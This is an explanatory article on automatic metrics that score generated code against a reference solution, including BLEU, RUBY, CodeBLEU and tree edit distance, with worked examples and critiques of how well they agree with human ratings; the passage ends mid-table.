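# Metrics that score generated code against a reference solution: RUBY, CodeBLEU, CrystalBLEU and CodeBERTScore

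## Scoring code by its overlap with a reference

RUBY, CodeBLEU, CrystalBLEU and CodeBERTScore are automatic metrics that score machine-written code, the *candidate*, by its similarity to a *reference*, a solution that people already accept as good. None of them runs the code. Each is an attempt to fix a different fault in BLEU, a score that Kishore Papineni and colleagues proposed in 2002 for machine translation and that software researchers later adopted. RUBY (2019) compares graphs of the two programs when a parser can handle the code. CodeBLEU (2020) adds keywords, syntax and the flow of values between variables to the comparison. CrystalBLEU (2022) excludes short sequences of text that nearly all programs in a language share. CodeBERTScore (2023) matches tokens by comparing vectors that a trained model computes.

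### Exact match, tests and similarity

Suppose the task is to return the average of a list `x`, and the reference is `return sum(x) / len(x)`. One model generates the incorrect `return sum(x) * len(x)`, and another generates the correct `return statistics.mean(x)`.

The strictest way to use the reference is to require the candidate to be identical to it, and both answers fail that test. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) object in *CodeBLEU* that exact match, which they call "perfect accuracy", undervalues programs that have the same logic in a different form. Renaming one variable is enough for a correct program to be marked wrong.

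Running the code avoids this. An evaluator runs the candidate on some inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones, and a candidate that passes every test counts as functionally correct however it is written. For the list `[2, 4, 6]` the reference returns 4 and the first candidate returns 36, so a single test exposes the error. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used this principle to build HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They object to reference matching because the programs equivalent to any one reference form a large and complex space, and a match-based score compares the candidate with only one program in that space.

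Chen and colleagues report results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes its tests. If a model makes n attempts and c of them pass, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. The fraction is the chance that a random pick of k attempts holds nothing but failures. With five attempts of which two pass, pass@1 is 0.4 and pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. *Evaluating SAP Joule for Code Generation* (2025) describes running tests as the de facto standard in publications on new code models.

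Tests can also miss errors. The wrong candidate and the reference both return 5 on the list `[5]`, so a test suite made only of one-element lists would pass the candidate. In *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation*, Ghosh Paul, Zhu and Bayley note that a test result is only as reliable as the tests, and that HumanEval+, a later extension of HumanEval, raises the average to about 775 tests per problem. They also point out, as evaluators seldom do, that scripted tests miss unwanted side effects, such as deleting files, in code that otherwise does what it should.

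Still, there is little reason to prefer a similarity score where good tests exist and the code will run, but often one of those conditions fails. Writing tests is slow and expensive. Among the 14 code-generation benchmarks that Ghosh Paul and colleagues tabulate, R-benchmark (351 tasks in the language R) and JuICe (3,700 Python tasks) have reference solutions but no tests. Sometimes the candidate is only a fragment. In *CodeBERTScore*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that predicts the first line of a `for` loop without its body, which may help a programmer while typing but does not parse, so it cannot run.

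Running generated code safely also takes work. Generated programs are often incorrect and may do harm when they run, so Chen and colleagues had to build a sandbox that shields the host machine and blocks nearly all network traffic. Real software is also much larger than a benchmark puzzle. When Alizadeh, Saurabh and Castor (2026), in *Green AI*, measured the energy use of 25 open-weight models, they ran tests on small self-contained tasks but used exact match and edit similarity for 2,100 next-line completions from whole code repositories. Running the repository code would have meant resolving its dependencies and building complete systems. Edit similarity is based on *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another.

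Overlap scores can also help when tests are available, because pass or fail is a coarse signal and a model may fail every test early in training. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a system for generating code in several languages, therefore tracks CodeBLEU as a smooth indicator of whether training is stable but never uses it to choose a model, which seems sensible.

Some researchers go further and consider resemblance worth measuring in its own right. Alizadeh and colleagues argue that a model given a whole repository should follow its naming conventions, and that nearly correct code still saves a developer typing. Ghosh Paul and colleagues cite a study of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, which found that productivity depended less on whether a suggestion was correct than on whether it was a useful starting point.

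This argument is weak because a small difference in text is not always easy to repair. *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2025) compares a function that checks for palindromes with a mutant in which `==` replaces `!=`. The pair has a surface similarity of 0.99 and a functional similarity of 0.00. Surface similarity here is the average of text and syntax-tree similarity. A one-line rewrite that behaves exactly like the original scores 0.48 for surface similarity and 1.00 for functional similarity. A developer who accepts the mutant has to find the bug, even though fixing it takes almost no typing. Yet reference-based scores remain common. Dristi and Dwyer counted 93 papers from 2021 to 2025 that used CodeBLEU in their evaluation.

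### How BLEU works

BLEU treats both pieces of code as sequences of *tokens* (names, symbols, keywords) and counts how many short runs of tokens they share. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive tokens. The reference `return sum(x) / len(x)` has ten tokens:

`return` `sum` `(` `x` `)` `/` `len` `(` `x` `)`

For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the number of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, divided by the number of n-grams in the candidate. The count is *clipped*, meaning that an n-gram earns credit at most as often as it occurs in the reference. A candidate made of ten copies of `x` would get 2/10 for single tokens, since the reference contains `x` twice. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty BP:

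BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Here c is the length of the candidate and r the length of the reference. BP is also 1 when the lengths are equal. The penalty is needed because precision alone favours short answers. For example, the single token `return` would have a perfect p₁. The result lies between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

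The wrong candidate has `*` where the reference has `/`, so one of its ten single tokens, two of its nine pairs, three of its eight triples and four of its seven 4-grams don't match. The product of the four precisions is 3/16, and its fourth root is about 0.66. The right candidate has seven tokens and shares `return` and the closing `(x)` with the reference, but no 4-gram.

| | `return sum(x) * len(x)` (wrong) | `return statistics.mean(x)` (right) |
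|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 9/10 | 4/7 |
| p₂ | 7/9 | 2/6 |
| p₃ | 5/8 | 1/5 |
| p₄ | 3/7 | 0/4 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.65 |
| BLEU | 0.66 | 0 |
| BLEU, add-one smoothing | 0.70 | 0.23 |

The zero comes from the geometric mean, which is zero whenever any of its factors is zero. BLEU's inventors meant it for whole documents, in which some sentence nearly always has a matching 4-gram. On single sentences or lines of code, zeros are common. *Smoothing* replaces them with small values. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compares seven smoothing methods. One puts a small constant in place of a zero count. Another, add-one smoothing, adds 1 to both the matches and the total for every n above 1, which gives the last row of the table. The right answer no longer scores zero, but the wrong one still scores three times as high, because smoothing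 doesn't change the underlying comparison.

BLEU checks the order of tokens within each n-gram but not the order of the n-grams themselves. *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?* (Tran et al., 2019) illustrates this with the reference "A B C D" and the candidates "A B E C D" and "C D E A B", which get the same score because they contain the same matching phrases. If "A B" opens a file, "E" reads it and "C D" closes it, the second candidate closes the file before opening it.

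The score also depends on how the text is split into tokens. If the example is split only at spaces, so that `sum(x)` is one token, the wrong candidate has no matching triple and its score drops from 0.66 to 0. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) mention in *Tangled up in BLEU* that machine translation researchers adopted a standard implementation because of this sensitivity to settings and preprocessing. BLEU scores from different papers are comparable only if both teams tokenised the same way.

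### Trees, graphs and vectors

The successors to BLEU use four representations of a program that are meant to reflect its behaviour more closely than its text does.

An *abstract syntax tree* (AST) is the tree that a parser builds to show how statements and expressions nest, leaving out spaces and line breaks. The reference's tree has a `return` at the top, a division below it, and calls to `sum` and `len` below the division, each with `x` as its argument. The wrong candidate's tree is the same except that it has a multiplication instead of the division, whereas the right candidate's tree has a single call under its `return`. Comparing trees therefore still favors the wrong candidate.

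*Data flow* records which variable's value comes from which other variable. Spread the same calculation over four lines:

```
total = sum(x)
n = len(x)
mean = total / n
return mean
```

The function's data-flow graph has arrows from `x` to `total` and `n`, and from both of those to `mean`, which supplies the returned value. If the last line is changed to `return total`, nearly every token still matches and the syntax tree keeps its shape, but the graph changes because the returned value now comes from `total`.

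A *program dependence graph* (PDG) has whole statements as its nodes. It links each statement to the ones whose values it needs and to the conditions that decide whether it runs. If a programmer inserts `if n == 0: return 0` before the division, the graph gains a link from the test `n == 0` to `return 0`. The first two lines above do not depend on each other, so swapping them changes the text but not the PDG.

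An *embedding* is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that a trained model uses to represent a token in its context. Tokens that play similar roles have similar embeddings, so `mean` would probably be nearer to `average` than to `close`. The same `x` has slightly different embeddings in `sum(x)` and `open(x)` because the context differs. Trees and graphs are built by fixed rules and need code that a parser accepts. Embeddings can be computed for any string of tokens, but they depend on what the model learned in training.

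### What agreement with people or tests means

Researchers evaluate a metric by correlating its scores with programmers' ratings or test results for the same candidates. The three usual correlation coefficients all range from −1 (perfect disagreement) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement).

*Pearson's r* measures how close the paired values lie to a straight line. For metric scores xᵢ and ratings yᵢ with means x̄ and ȳ,

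r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

*Spearman's ρ* applies the same idea to ranks, and so ignores the size of the gaps. With n items, no ties, and dᵢ as the difference between an item's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

*Kendall's τ* goes through all pairs of items and compares the number C that both sides put in the same order with the number D that they put in opposite orders:

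τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Suppose programmers rate four snippets 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a metric scores them 0.20, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.90, which puts one pair in the wrong order. For these data, Pearson's r is 0.83, Spearman's ρ is 0.80 and Kendall's τ is 0.67, so a τ of 0.5 in one paper may well indicate closer agreement than an r of 0.6 in another. Ties complicate the calculation, and they are common in test results because every candidate either passes or fails. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of τ that adjusts the denominator for tied pairs.

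The choice of correlation coefficient matters less than which scores are correlated. In a *system-level* correlation, each point is one system's average metric score and average human rating over all tasks. A correlation over single outputs uses the individual scores instead. It can compare several candidates for the same task, as Zhou and colleagues do when they compute τ, or one system's outputs across tasks.

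System-level agreement is easier to reach than snippet-level agreement, mostly because averaging reduces error. Suppose a metric's score for a snippet is the snippet's true quality plus an error of typical size 0.2. If the errors are independent, averaging over 100 snippets reduces the typical error to 0.02. A quality gap of 0.05 between two systems is then visible in the averages, though it is too small to detect in any one pair of snippets.

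Gao and colleagues measured the difference on 30 sets of human ratings for summaries, translations, stories, dialogue and descriptions of data. BLEU's average correlation with the human ratings was about 0.52 across systems and −0.01 within the outputs of a single system. Their best language-model judges also showed a gap, with correlations of 0.93 across systems and 0.39 within one. These outputs were texts rather than programs, but the averaging works the same way for code. Chen and Cherry found a similar pattern when they tested their smoothing methods on translations into English. The best method raised sentence-level τ from 0.165 to 0.236, while the system-level Spearman correlation was 0.887 for every method.

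High system-level correlations also tend to be based on few data points. Ren and colleagues compared three or four systems for each task when they evaluated CodeBLEU, and a metric that ordered three systems at random would get the order right one time in six. One very bad system can also produce a high correlation on its own. In the toy example above, dropping the snippet that scored 0.90 lowers Pearson's r from 0.83 to 0.50. Mathur and colleagues found the same effect in the 2019 results of an annual machine translation contest. For English to Kazakh, BLEU's correlation with human judgement fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when they removed two outliers from the eleven systems. For English to German, the correlation for a metric named YiSi-2 fell from 0.92 to −0.01 when they removed two outliers from the 22 systems.

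## RUBY: comparing program graphs where the code can be parsed

RUBY came out of an attempt to show that BLEU is a poor measure of translated code. Tran and colleagues studied models that translate Java methods into C#. They collected 34,209 pairs of methods from nine open-source projects that developers had written in Java and later ported to C# by hand, and used the C# versions as references. They split the pairs into ten parts and translated each part with a model trained on the other nine.

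### The Java-to-C# study

The study compared three real translation models. lpSMT translates code in short phrases, much as older systems translated sentences. mppSMT translates within each syntactic unit, then assembles the pieces. GNMT is Google's neural translation system. For each model, the team randomly selected 375 translated methods, and one developer with more than eight years of experience in both languages graded them.

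A grade of 4 meant that the translation did the same thing as the reference. A 3 meant that the developer would want to repair the code, a 2 that they were undecided, a 1 that they would not want to repair it but could reuse parts, and a 0 that it was useless. The developer gave 2,250 grades in about 45 hours, or about 72 seconds each, which is not long to read a Java original, its C# reference and the translation. Because only one developer graded the translations, we can't tell how far a second would have agreed. The paper divides the grades by 4 so that they run from 0 to 1 like the metrics.

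BLEU can miss errors that stop code from compiling. A Java constructor calls its parent class's constructor inside its own body, whereas in C# the call belongs in the header, before the opening brace. lpSMT put the brace in the middle of the call, as `base(ta {, initialSize);`. The translation does not compile, but it gets a BLEU score of 0.673 because nearly all its tokens are right. BLEU can also score correct code too low. mppSMT replaced a loop over the items of a list with an equivalent loop over their positions, and the developer gave the result full marks, but its BLEU score was only 0.40. Part of that loss came from a space before a bracket in only one of the versions, which made the tokeniser split the same method name differently in each.

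Tran and colleagues then built a fourth model to exploit BLEU's insensitivity to the order of matching phrases. The idea comes from *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006). If a translation has k words and b pairs of neighbouring words that match the reference, cutting it at every pair that does not match gives k − b blocks. Shuffling those blocks cannot lose a matching n-gram, so (k − b)! orderings score about the same or better. The 2006 paper's example sentence has 18 words and 10 matching pairs, which gives 8! = 40,320 orderings.

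The fourth model, p-mppSMT, is mppSMT with its output shuffled in this way. In one example the method's name ends up after its last statement. The two models have identical average BLEU scores, but the developer's average grade falls from 0.88 to 0.62, or about one step on the five-step scale. (A later table in the same paper gives mppSMT's average as 0.914, and the paper does not explain the difference.) The experiment shows that models with equal BLEU scores can differ greatly in quality, but not how often BLEU misleads in practice, because no real translator shuffles its output like this.

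### Three similarities and a fallback rule

The proposed replacement measures how much work it would take to turn the candidate into the reference. It can do this at three levels. *String similarity* (STS) compares the two programs as sequences of tokens, *tree similarity* (TRS) compares their abstract syntax trees, and *graph similarity* (GRS) compares their program dependence graphs. For a reference R and a candidate T,

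STS = 1 − SED / max(length of R, length of T)

TRS = 1 − TED / (size of R's tree + size of T's tree)

GRS = 1 − GED / (size of R's graph + size of T's graph)

SED, TED and GED are the edit distances between the two strings, the two trees and the two graphs. The size of a tree is its number of nodes, and the size of a graph is its number of vertices plus its number of edges. The tree edits are adding, deleting, replacing and moving a node. The graph edits are inserting, deleting and substituting a vertex or an edge. Computing the exact graph edit distance is NP-hard and takes too long on large graphs, so RUBY uses an approximation called Exas.

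RUBY uses GRS if a tool can build dependence graphs for both programs, and TRS if it can build only syntax trees for both. Otherwise it uses STS, which is always available because any text can be split into tokens. Tran and colleagues expected the more abstract representations to follow a program's meaning more closely, since two programs with quite different text can have identical graphs.

The four-line average from the previous section (`total = sum(x)`, `n = len(x)`, `mean = total / n`, `return mean`) has 19 tokens. If each statement is one vertex, labelled with its text, the graph has four vertices and three edges, so the graph's size is 7.

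| Candidate | Behaviour | STS | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two lines swapped | correct | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| `*` in place of `/` | wrong | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| `return statistics.mean(x)` | correct | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Swapping the two lines changes four tokens but leaves the graph unchanged, so the graph comparison ranks the correct candidate above the wrong one, while the string comparison does not. The multiplication is a single substitution, which gives 1 − 1/14. The library call is correct but shares almost nothing with the reference in either comparison, and turning one graph into the other takes seven edits out of a combined size of eight. A dependence graph therefore corrects for the order of independent statements, but it cannot recognise a different way of solving the problem and barely penalises a small change that makes the result wrong.

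### Half of the scores are string scores

RUBY's main result is a correlation of 0.775 with the developer's grades, compared with 0.583 for BLEU. Both numbers are averages of three Spearman correlations, one per model.

| | mppSMT | lpSMT | GNMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a graph (of 375) | 239 | 75 | 128 |
| Outputs with a tree but no graph | 53 | 48 | 27 |
| Outputs with neither | 83 | 252 | 220 |
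| Correlation of STS with grades | 0.549 | 0.533 | 0.692 |
| Correlation of TRS with grades | 0.820 | 0.786 | 0.734 |
| Correlation of GRS with grades | 0.910 | 0.823 | 0.927 |
| Correlation of RUBY with grades | 0.815 | 0.747 | 0.764 |
| Correlation of BLEU with grades | 0.523 | 0.570 | 0.658 |

For every model, the correlation rises from strings to trees to graphs, and the paper uses this to argue for comparing programs at the highest level available. But the rows cover different sets of outputs. lpSMT's graph correlation of 0.823 comes from the 75 translations, one in five, that were well-formed enough for a dependence graph. The paper gives no string or BLEU correlation for those 75 alone, so its correlations don't show whether graphs are better than strings on the same outputs. Some of the rise may come from dropping the broken translations, which are harder for any automatic metric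 to score.

Although RUBY is known for comparing program graphs, it did so for only 39% of the three models' outputs. It scored 442 outputs as graphs, 128 as trees and 555 as strings, so 49% of its scores are plain token edit distance. For lpSMT, that share is 67%.

lpSMT's results contain a puzzle. RUBY and string similarity give the same score to 252 of its 375 outputs, yet RUBY's correlation is 0.747 and string similarity's is 0.533. The gain has to come from the other 123, and it probably has two causes. Trees and graphs may rank those 123 outputs better among themselves. But code that parses is also better code on average, and under RUBY it moves to a formula that gives higher scores. RUBY thus rewards a candidate for parsing at all, and a string score with a fixed bonus for parsing might have closed some of the gap. Tran and colleagues did not try one.

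The grades also suit RUBY because they record, on a scale from 0 to 3, whether a developer would bother to repair the code, and an edit distance counts repairs. A metric can match these grades well without measuring whether the code works.

In the comparison of whole models, RUBY's averages were 0.743 for GNMT, 0.886 for lpSMT and 0.905 for mppSMT, and the developer's were 0.714, 0.879 and 0.914. RUBY and the developer ranked the models in the same order, and their averages were within 0.03 of each other, but the comparison covers only three models. RUBY also scored the shuffled model below the original. That is a weak test, because shuffling was designed to exploit a score that ignores the order of phrases, and any measure sensitive to order, including token edit distance, would also score the shuffled model lower.

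A follow-up analysis used an algorithm to search for the largest subset of outputs on which RUBY and the developer agree. It found 308 outputs with a correlation of about 0.95, but this figure does not measure RUBY's accuracy because the algorithm picked the outputs for their agreement. In 32 of the 308, the translation did the same thing as the reference with different tokens, as with the rewritten loop, and only the graph comparison fully captured that. The outputs outside the subset included code with a syntax error that a person could still understand, which RUBY could score only by comparing strings.

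### Two scales in one average

The string formula divides by the longer program, and the other two formulas divide by both programs added together. Take two trees of the same shape with n nodes each and not one label in common. Replacing every node takes n edits, so TRS is 1 − n/2n = 0.5. Two token sequences of equal length with nothing in common also need n replacements, but their STS is 1 − n/n = 0. A score of 0.5 therefore means "half of the tokens are right" for code that doesn't parse, and it can mean "the same outline with everything in it wrong" for code that does. (Tree scores can still fall below 0.5, when the two trees differ a lot in size or shape.)

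The definition of the string distance is also ambiguous. Tran and colleagues cite Levenshtein's distance, which counts a replacement as one edit, but they describe theirs as the number of tokens a user must delete or add. If that description is literal, a replacement counts as two edits, and two strings of equal length with no tokens in common would score −1.

Because RUBY mixes scales, a small change to the code can change the score disproportionately. Suppose the reference is `return sum(x) / len(x)` and a model generates the correct `return statistics.mean(x` without its closing bracket. The candidate cannot be parsed, so RUBY uses its STS, which is 0.30. Adding the bracket raises the STS to 0.40, but the code can now be parsed, so RUBY uses TRS instead. The reference tree has six nodes (the return, the division, two calls and two arguments), the candidate tree has three, and four edits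 separate them, so TRS is 1 − 4/9 = 0.56. The bracket adds 0.26 to the RUBY score, and 0.16 of that comes from the change of formula.

An average over a test set mixes scores from both scales, in proportions that depend on how often each model's code parses. Two models can have the same RUBY average even if one writes parsable code that is mostly wrong and the other writes nearly correct code with syntax errors. Normalizing every score the same way could have avoided this. *Evaluating the robustness of source code plagiarism detection tools* (2021) also computes edit distances on text, tokens, trees and graphs, but divides all four by the size of the larger program.

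RUBY users also have to decide such details themselves. Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*, found no reference implementation and wrote their own, which gave nearly equal scores, 43.3 and 43.5 out of 100, to two models that programmers rated 8.7 and 26.7. Because implementations can differ, RUBY scores from different papers may not be comparable, much as BLEU scores depend on the tokeniser.

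### Tree edit distance after RUBY

Later researchers have mostly kept the middle level and dropped the rest. The best-known version is TSED, short for Tree Similarity of Edit Distance, which an overlapping team had introduced in 2023 for database queries. Song, Lothritz and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Code Similarity Evaluation with Abstract Syntax Tree Edit Distance*, extended it to 48 programming languages:

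TSED = max(1 − TED / max(size of R's tree, size of T's tree), 0)

The denominator is now the size of the larger tree, so two trees with the same shape but no labels in common score 0 instead of 0.5. On the one-line example, the wrong candidate with `*` still scores far higher than the correct `return statistics.mean(x)`, 0.83 against 0.33. RUBY's tree formula gives them 0.92 and 0.56.

The outer maximum keeps the score from falling below 0 when there are more tree edits than nodes in the larger tree. For example, a chain of ten nested nodes and a single node with nine children have ten nodes each. If all their labels differ, the edits can preserve only one parent–child link, so the shortest sequence has two replacements, eight deletions and eight insertions. Without the maximum, those 18 edits would give a score of −0.8. *OpenClassGen* (2025), which uses TSED to score generated Python classes,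 omits the maximum from the formula but still gives the range as 0 to 1.

TSED also does without RUBY's fallback. Song and colleagues use tree-sitter, a parser that builds a tree even when the code has syntax errors, and they report no failures on any of their six languages, so every candidate is scored on the same scale. However, because broken code also gets a tree, its score no longer shows that it will not run.

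To see whether the score reflects correctness, Song and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write solutions in six languages and ran them. They then looked for the threshold on each metric that best separated working code from failing code.

| Language | Solutions that worked (%) | TSED accuracy (%) | BLEU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 65.5 | 65.0 | 57.6 |
| Python | 68.4 | 60.6 | 61.5 |
| JavaScript | 68.1 | 60.0 | 52.7 |
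| TypeScript | 66.4 | 58.2 | 55.5 |
| Ruby | 64.3 | 53.1 | 44.9 |
| Kotlin | 55.7 | 68.2 | 64.6 |

TSED beats BLEU in every language except Python, and Song and colleagues present this as a success. The first column, the share of solutions that worked, is a better comparison because it is also the accuracy of labelling every solution correct. That baseline beats TSED in five of the six languages. The thresholds were probably chosen to maximise F1, a score that balances missed and false detections, because a threshold chosen for accuracy could always have matched the baseline. Even so, only the Kotlin result suggests that the tree score carries much information about whether code runs.

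How much to penalize each kind of edit is also unsettled. Song and colleagues found that on Java, an insertion weight of 0.8, with deletion and renaming at 1, agreed most closely with similarity scores from GPT-4. But when they had GPT-4 score the same pairs again, its scores changed by about 0.19 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes them a noisy target for tuning a weight by 0.2. *From Interface to Inference* (2026), a study of models that can write tokens in any order, uses TSED with no penalty for renaming and describes it as more permissive than its own main metric, which penalizes renames. Without that penalty, the trees for `sum(x) * len(x)` and `sum(x) / len(x)` count as identical, so if one is the reference, the other gets a perfect score despite being wrong.

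Which part of the program is compared matters at least as much. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) compares vulnerable functions with benign ones. Edit similarity averaged 0.27 over the whole tree and 0.82 over the region a patch had changed. The second number is higher partly because its formula counts only the edits in the changed region but divides them by the size of the full tree. Either number could be reported as "tree similarity", and a reader would draw opposite conclusions from them.

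For small edits, comparing syntax trees may add very little to plain Levenshtein distance. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) measures how much models rewrite code beyond what a bug fix requires. Over 1,123 correct repairs, a syntax-tree distance had a Spearman correlation of 0.910 with Levenshtein distance, and both ranked the models in the same order. The study uses Levenshtein distance as its main measure.

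Relying on structure alone can also be a weakness in plagiarism detection. In *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, Ebrahim and Joy (2026) found that RUBY separated copied from independent programs better than TSED did. They attribute this to TSED's reliance on structure, which can change when statements are reordered or wrapper code is added.

Tree distance is better justified when the goal is to compare the structure of code. *Code Roulette* (2025) uses TSED to measure how much a model's code changes when the prompt is reworded, and warns that the score captures syntax rather than function. A large difference between two working programs still matters in that study, because a developer has to review the unfamiliar code.

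*Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (2025) applies the method to low-code workflows, sequences of ready-made steps and conditions that users assemble with little coding. Its tree score, FlowSim, correlated well with human evaluation, which makes sense because a workflow has far fewer equivalent forms than a program. FlowSim still compares each workflow with one reference, although several may be valid, and still requires text inputs to match exactly. It also ignores impossible structures, such as an ELSE step with no IF before it, so the team counts those separately.

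## CodeBLEU: adding keywords, syntax and data flow to BLEU

CodeBLEU makes four comparisons for every candidate and adds up the scores, whereas RUBY makes only one, which depends on whether a parser accepts the code. The four are BLEU and three new terms, each of which Ren and colleagues base on a difference between code and natural language. First, a programming language has a small set of reserved words, so they think a matching keyword should count for more than any other matching token. Second, code has a tree structure, which a score based on sequences ignores. Third, an instruction has one fixed meaning, so it should be possible to compare what two programs compute.

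### The four terms

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × BLEU_weight + γ × Match_ast + δ × Match_df

The weights α, β, γ and δ add up to 1. The paper starts with 0.25 for each ("equal weights" below) and ends by recommending 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4.

BLEU is the ordinary score over runs of one to four tokens. **BLEU_weight** looks at single tokens only, and a keyword such as `return` or `int` weighs five times as much as any other token:

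BLEU_weight = BP × (weight of the candidate's matching tokens) / (weight of all the candidate's tokens)

BP is the same brevity penalty as in BLEU. The wrong candidate from the opening example, `return sum(x) * len(x)`, differs from the reference, `return sum(x) / len(x)`, only in its operator. The keyword `return` has weight 5 and the other nine tokens have weight 1 each, for a total of 14, so the weighted precision is 13/14, or 0.93. If the candidate had the right operator but began with `yield` instead of `return`, its weighted precision would be 9/14, or 0.64. Unweighted precision is 0.90 in both cases.

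**Match_ast** compares abstract syntax trees:

Match_ast = (reference subtrees that also occur in the candidate) / (all reference subtrees)

A subtree is a node together with everything below it. Ren and colleagues build the trees with the tree-sitter parser. They remove the leaves, which hold the names of variables and functions, because they consider naming unimportant. Renaming a variable therefore does not lower the score for this term.

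**Match_df** does the same for data flow:

Match_df = (reference data-flow edges that also occur in the candidate) / (all reference data-flow edges)

An edge is one arrow in the data-flow graph. Before the comparison, the metric renames the variables `var_0`, `var_1` and so on, in order of appearance, and ignores their positions in the code.

Ren and colleagues motivate this term with a Java method that sums an array's elements in `x`, divides by the length to get the mean `y`, and returns `y`. The candidate is identical except that it returns `x`. BLEU is 95.47 out of 100 and Match_ast is 100, so only the data flow reveals the mistake. The paper gives no data-flow score for the pair, but a similar example shows how much the term can lower CodeBLEU. The four-line Python average has variables `x`, `total`, `n` and `mean`, which become `var_0` to `var_3`. A simplified count has five edges: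 0→1, 0→2, 1→3, 2→3, and 3→3 for the returned `mean`, whose value comes from the earlier `mean`. If the last line is `return total`, the final edge becomes 1→1 and the other four still match. The term falls to 0.80, which lowers CodeBLEU by 0.05 with equal weights and by 0.08 with the recommended ones.

A harmless change can lower the data-flow term much more. Suppose the candidate begins with `data = list(x)` and then uses `data` in place of `x`. The result is still correct, but `data` is now `var_1`, and every later variable moves up by one. The candidate's edges are 0→1, 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 3→4 and 4→4. Two of the reference's five edges are among them, both by coincidence. For example, 0→1 links `x` to `total` in the reference but `x` to `data` in the candidate. The term falls to 0.40, a loss three times as large as the one for returning the wrong variable.

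### Two worked examples

The paper's first example is a short Java method with a parameter `d`. The candidate differs from the reference in four places. It converts the result to `float` instead of `int`, uses `c` instead of `d` once, writes `0` as `0.0`, and lacks the final brace.

| Term | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | | 75.43 |
| BLEU_weight | keywords `public`, `static`, `int`, `return` and `double` count five times | 74.91 |
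| Match_ast | 13 of 21 subtrees | 61.90 |
| Match_df | 2 of 3 edges | 66.67 |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | average of the four | 69.73 |

The reference has three data-flow entries, one for each `d`. The `d` in the parameter list has no source, and the other two get their values from it. The candidate has only two entries, because nothing declares `c`. CodeBLEU is 5.7 points lower than BLEU here, which Ren and colleagues count as a success, but the candidate still scores about 70 even though it won't compile.

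In the second example, the candidate differs from the reference only in a variable name, so it is correct. The paper gives two conflicting sets of scores for it. The caption lists 68.14 for BLEU and 83.97 for CodeBLEU, while the text lists 75.71 for BLEU, 76.46 for BLEU_weight and 100 for each structural term, which average to 88.04. Both posted versions of the paper contain this mismatch. The scores in the text are consistent with each other, but with both structural terms at 100, the caption's total would require a BLEU_weight of 67.74, which appears nowhere in the paper.

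BLEU ranks the correct method below the broken one from the first example if the caption's 68.14 is used, but scores the two almost the same if the text's 75.71 is used. CodeBLEU ranks the correct method higher either way, though it still takes off between 12 and 16 points for a different name. The recommended weights do better on this pair, giving about 66 to the broken method and about 95 to the correct one (using the numbers in the text).

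### Ten judges and eleven systems

Ren and colleagues tested CodeBLEU on three tasks. The *text-to-code* task is to write a Java method from its documentation and a list of the other members of the class. The *translation* task is to convert Java methods to C#, with data from four open-source projects that exist in both languages. The *bug repair* task, which the paper calls code refinement, is to fix a buggy Java function. Ren and colleagues scored 500 outputs per system. Ten people who knew Java and C# rated a random subset of 50 from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The paper doesn't report how closely the ten agreed.

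| Task | System | BLEU | Exact match (%) | CodeBLEU | Judges' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-code | Seq2Seq | 12.02 | 3.05 | 18.04 | 1.89 |
| | Seq2Action+MAML | 16.82 | 10.50 | 21.71 | 1.99 |
| | GPT-2 | 21.18 | 17.35 | 24.95 | 2.56 |
| | CodeGPT | 26.45 | 20.10 | 30.96 | 3.13 |
| Translation | PBSMT | 44.53 | 13.20 | 45.71 | 3.25 |
| | Transformer | 54.84 | 31.75 | 61.14 | 3.77 |
| | Transformer+CodeBERT | 80.18 | 60.20 | 82.74 | 4.04 |
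| | Human programmers | 81.14 | 63.50 | 84.75 | 4.25 |
| Bug repair | LSTM | 90.35 | 3.00 | 80.81 | 1.38 |
| | Transformer | 91.40 | 7.01 | 82.16 | 1.55 |
| | Transformer+CodeBERT | 92.80 | 17.60 | 83.85 | 2.02 |

Within each task, every metric ranks the systems as the judges did, but scores are not comparable across tasks. A system with a CodeBLEU of 84 was rated 2 in bug repair, while one with a CodeBLEU of 31 was rated 3 in text-to-code. This is probably because a buggy function is already almost identical to its fixed version, so a system scores highly by changing very little. Over all eleven systems, the Pearson correlation between CodeBLEU and the ratings is only about 0.16. Human translators scored 84.75, two points more than the best model, so even expert code loses 15 points for differing from the reference.

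The main results are the Pearson correlations within each task. The same table can include the paper's test of each term on its own.

| Score | Text-to-code | Translation | Bug repair |
|---|---|---|---|
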